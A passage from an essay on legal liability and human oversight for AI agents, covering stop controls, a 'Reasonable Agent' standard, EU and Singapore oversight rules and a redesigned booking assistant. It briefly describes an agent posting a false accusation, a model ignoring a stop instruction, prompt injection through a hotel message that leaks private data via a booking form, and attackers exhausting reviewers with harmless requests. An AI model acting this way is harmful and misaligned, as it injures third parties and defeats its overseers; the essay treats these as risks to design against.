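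For the booking assistant, the stop function should cancel its credentials, end every program and scheduled job that the task started, and discard unsent messages. It should then list what it could not reverse. If the connection failed during a payment, the software must check whether the payment went through before anyone retries it. All of this has to happen outside the model, so that it works even when the model does not follow the instruction to stop.

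Somebody also has to be available to use the control. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, and a way to pass the problem on. At the travel firm, the reviewer might be an engineer who can shut down an assistant at 2 a.m. without first asking a director. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default if nobody answers.

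### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao turns several of these measures into a standard of care for developers, called the "Reasonable Agent" standard. It requires four features:

- **Confirmation gates.** Before a high-risk act, such as a permanent deletion or a large payment, the AI agent describes what it plans to do and obtains approval.
- **Epistemic transparency.** The AI agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is whenever someone might rely on its advice for an important decision.
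- **Runtime grounding.** During a long task, the system checks that the AI agent is still pursuing the user's goal. It might renew permissions, limit the number of tool calls or have a separate program evaluate the work.
- **Forensic logs.** The company keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions.

Coding products already have gates for technical risks, such as running a command or changing a file. Yao's standard would add gates for legal risks, which often come from technically trivial actions such as posting an accusation on a blog.

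Switching to an autonomous mode can increase the user's share of the loss only if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Even then, permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing accusations against a stranger, and the developer's design would still be defective if nothing stopped the AI agent from doing so.

Yao proposes that courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging. For the hosted booking assistant, that party would usually be the travel firm. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, it would probably be the anonymous operator, who ran the software. An AI agent's own explanation cannot replace missing logs. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely only on records that the surrounding infrastructure made at the time.

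Yao considers the standard practical because a court can check whether a product has these features without understanding machine learning. That is an advantage, but a product can have a confirmation gate that nobody reads, and Yao accepts that users may get used to the gates. A court should therefore also ask what the company knew about how well its gates worked. Yao has not tested the standard on users or against court decisions.

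### Oversight duties in the EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents certain risks, it must suspend use and report the problem.

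These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Some transparency rules were not postponed, including one on disclosing chatbots.

Even then, Articles 14 and 26 probably won't cover the booking assistant. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is not high-risk by the listed-fields route if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An AI agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but one that can spend $9,000 of a consultant's money would not. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment system into smaller AI agents, because they would be assessed together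 under the guidelines, according to Freshfields. Only separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work might be exempt.

If the assistant were high-risk, the Act would also make the consultant its deployer, because she uses it for work, and she would owe the duties in Article 26. The travel firm would owe the supplier's duties. Oddly, the consultant, a sole trader, would have to appoint a competent overseer, presumably herself, for a system whose workings she cannot see.

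Singapore's framework covers AI agents whatever their purpose. It is the only formal governance framework specific to agentic AI that Raji and Bashir found. The framework is guidance rather than law, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

IMDA's guidance is also more specific than the EU Act about how to check whether oversight works. It suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an AI agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving without reading, or that the proposals are good. To tell which, a company would need to insert a bad proposal occasionally and see whether reviewers catch it.

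One of IMDA's case studies shows how to use human attention sparingly. Dayos lets an AI agent handle the 60% of support tickets that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets. The user confirms the fix, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

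### When the approver takes the blame

A confirmation step can protect the company better than it protects anyone else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the term to a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day without the authority or information to prevent harm. On this view, the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. No court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the organisation behind the AI agent.

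Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that Uber's design relied on the driver to do that.

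The driver could have prevented the harm by watching the road and braking. Both the driver and the company can be at fault, but the driver's obvious mistake may draw attention away from the company, which should have expected it.

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand: a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin objects that the burden has no clear value for a human overseer. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify its findings by eye.

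The formula works better if *P* is the reduction in risk from the precaution. Suppose one trip in 5,000 leaks a $30,000 file, an expected loss of $6 a trip. Checking the assistant's emails costs the consultant 50 cents' worth of time per trip. If the approval screen is so vague that she catches only one leak in 20, checking saves 30 cents, less than it costs. If the screen shows the file's name and marks the recipient as new, and she catches half the leaks, the same effort saves $3. The care the law can reasonably require of her therefore depends on the screen the travel firm gives her.

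Requiring more approvals can weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that once a reviewer is at their limit, each extra request uses up attention that a dangerous one will need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure reveals it. An attacker could cause it by triggering dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

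A duty on the approver is fair only if they have enough information, time and power. They need to know what the AI agent will do, whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether outside text prompted it, and they need the expertise to judge that information. The AI agent has to wait for an answer, and the approver's workload must leave time to think. They must be able to refuse or change the action without being punished for any delay this causes.

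*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating overseers between tasks and choosing people who do not benefit from approval. A company can do this with its employees, but the consultant wants the trip and has nobody to swap with. Overseers also need training as well as time. Htin describes the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash, in which the pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned, and would therefore require deployers to train overseers on how their systems fail.

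When an approver lacks one of these things, the duty should stay with the company that designed the approval step. An employed approver usually has some protection in a civil claim, because the employer is vicariously liable and has more money. A user who approves actions on her own behalf lacks that protection, so a vague approval screen is riskier for her.

Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help victims who cannot inspect the system. But a developer could complete every document such a standard requires and still supply an approval screen that users do not understand, so the standard would have to include tests with real users.

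### When control becomes a reason to give it up

If liability follows control, companies have a reason to run AI agents through customers' computers, publish their models' weights or avoid looking at what their products do. Article 26 of the AI Act creates a small incentive of this kind. It requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control", so an organisation that leaves the logs with its supplier has less to keep.

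One answer is to base the duty on the control a company could reasonably have kept. The travel firm could have asked its suppliers for logs when it signed the contract, so it should not benefit from failing to ask. IMDA already advises companies to request such records and to restrict what an AI agent does if they cannot get them. But companies sometimes give up control for good reasons. A firm might design an assistant to run entirely on the user's laptop so that the firm can never read their files. A court would have to ask why the firm gave up control and whether it left someone else able to exercise that control.

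The law also imposes some duties that a person cannot pass on by hiring somebody else. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. She did not know about the fault, but California's highest court held her responsible because the duty to maintain the brakes was hers no matter who did the work. A similar rule would keep the travel firm responsible if it bought its stop function from a contractor and the function failed.

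English law is narrower. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson that contractors were running. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractors had been careless. One reason was that pupils depend on their school and have no say in how it performs its duties. The consultant also has no say in which suppliers the travel firm uses, but she is less vulnerable than a child. The hotel would have a weaker case because it had no existing relationship with the firm.

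Strict liability removes more of the incentive to remain ignorant, because a company must pay regardless of what it knew. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends it to stop companies from avoiding liability by citing an AI agent's autonomy. But a legislature still has to decide who is strictly liable. If it chooses the operator, a company can shift the liability by making its customers the operators. Liability for the seller is harder to avoid. Victims must still prove that the AI agent caused their loss, so companies would have a reason to keep poor records unless courts adopted something like Yao's rule on missing logs.

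### The booking assistant, redesigned

Suppose the travel firm rebuilds its assistant along these lines. The consultant again asks for a conference trip costing at most $1,500. She signs a mandate with that limit and gives the assistant read-only access to one travel folder until the following evening. The assistant has its own email address for bookings, so it does not need access to her mailbox. It finds a flight for $620 and a hotel for $690, then shows her both on one screen with the $1,310 total and the cancellation terms. She can change the plan or approve it, and the firm's program buys only what she approved.

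| Measure | (a) Deleted folder | (b) Flooded hotel | (c) $9,000 package | (d) False accusation | (e) Leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to one folder | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the file is elsewhere |
| Separate backup | Allows recovery | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mandate with a total cap | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if sellers or the card issuer enforce the cap | No effect | No effect |
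| Approval for purchases, public posts and emails to new addresses | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if she reads the price | Prevents it if she reads the post | May prevent it |
| Labels on private data | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the labels are right |
| Identification to websites | No effect | Lets the hotel block the assistant or call the firm | Lets the seller see the limit | No effect | No effect |
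| Request limits and a server-side stop | Stop may come too late | Prevents or shortens it | Stop may come too late | Stop may come too late | Stop may come too late |

Logs would prevent none of the five failures directly, but they would help the injured person prove what happened.

The payment cap would still not stop the assistant from emailing a seller to accept a $9,000 package and agree to pay by invoice. To prevent this, the firm would have to treat any message that accepts terms as a purchase, and its software might not recognise every such message. Removing the assistant's access to review sites would not stop it from emailing one hotel to say that another steals from its guests. In most legal systems, that can be defamation even if only one person reads it.

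In (e), an attacker could hide instructions in a message from a hotel that the consultant had already approved. The assistant might then put private information in the "special requests" box of a booking form, where a rule about new email addresses would not apply. Labels on private data would help only if the program checked every way the data could be sent out, including the form.

A limit on each user's requests might not protect the hotel in (b). If 500 customers' assistants each sent it one request a second, the hotel would receive 500 requests a second, even though every assistant could be within its limit. The consultant could not know about the other 499 assistants, and the model provider might not recognise that they were all contacting the same hotel. The travel firm could count the requests leaving its server and set a limit for each hotel.
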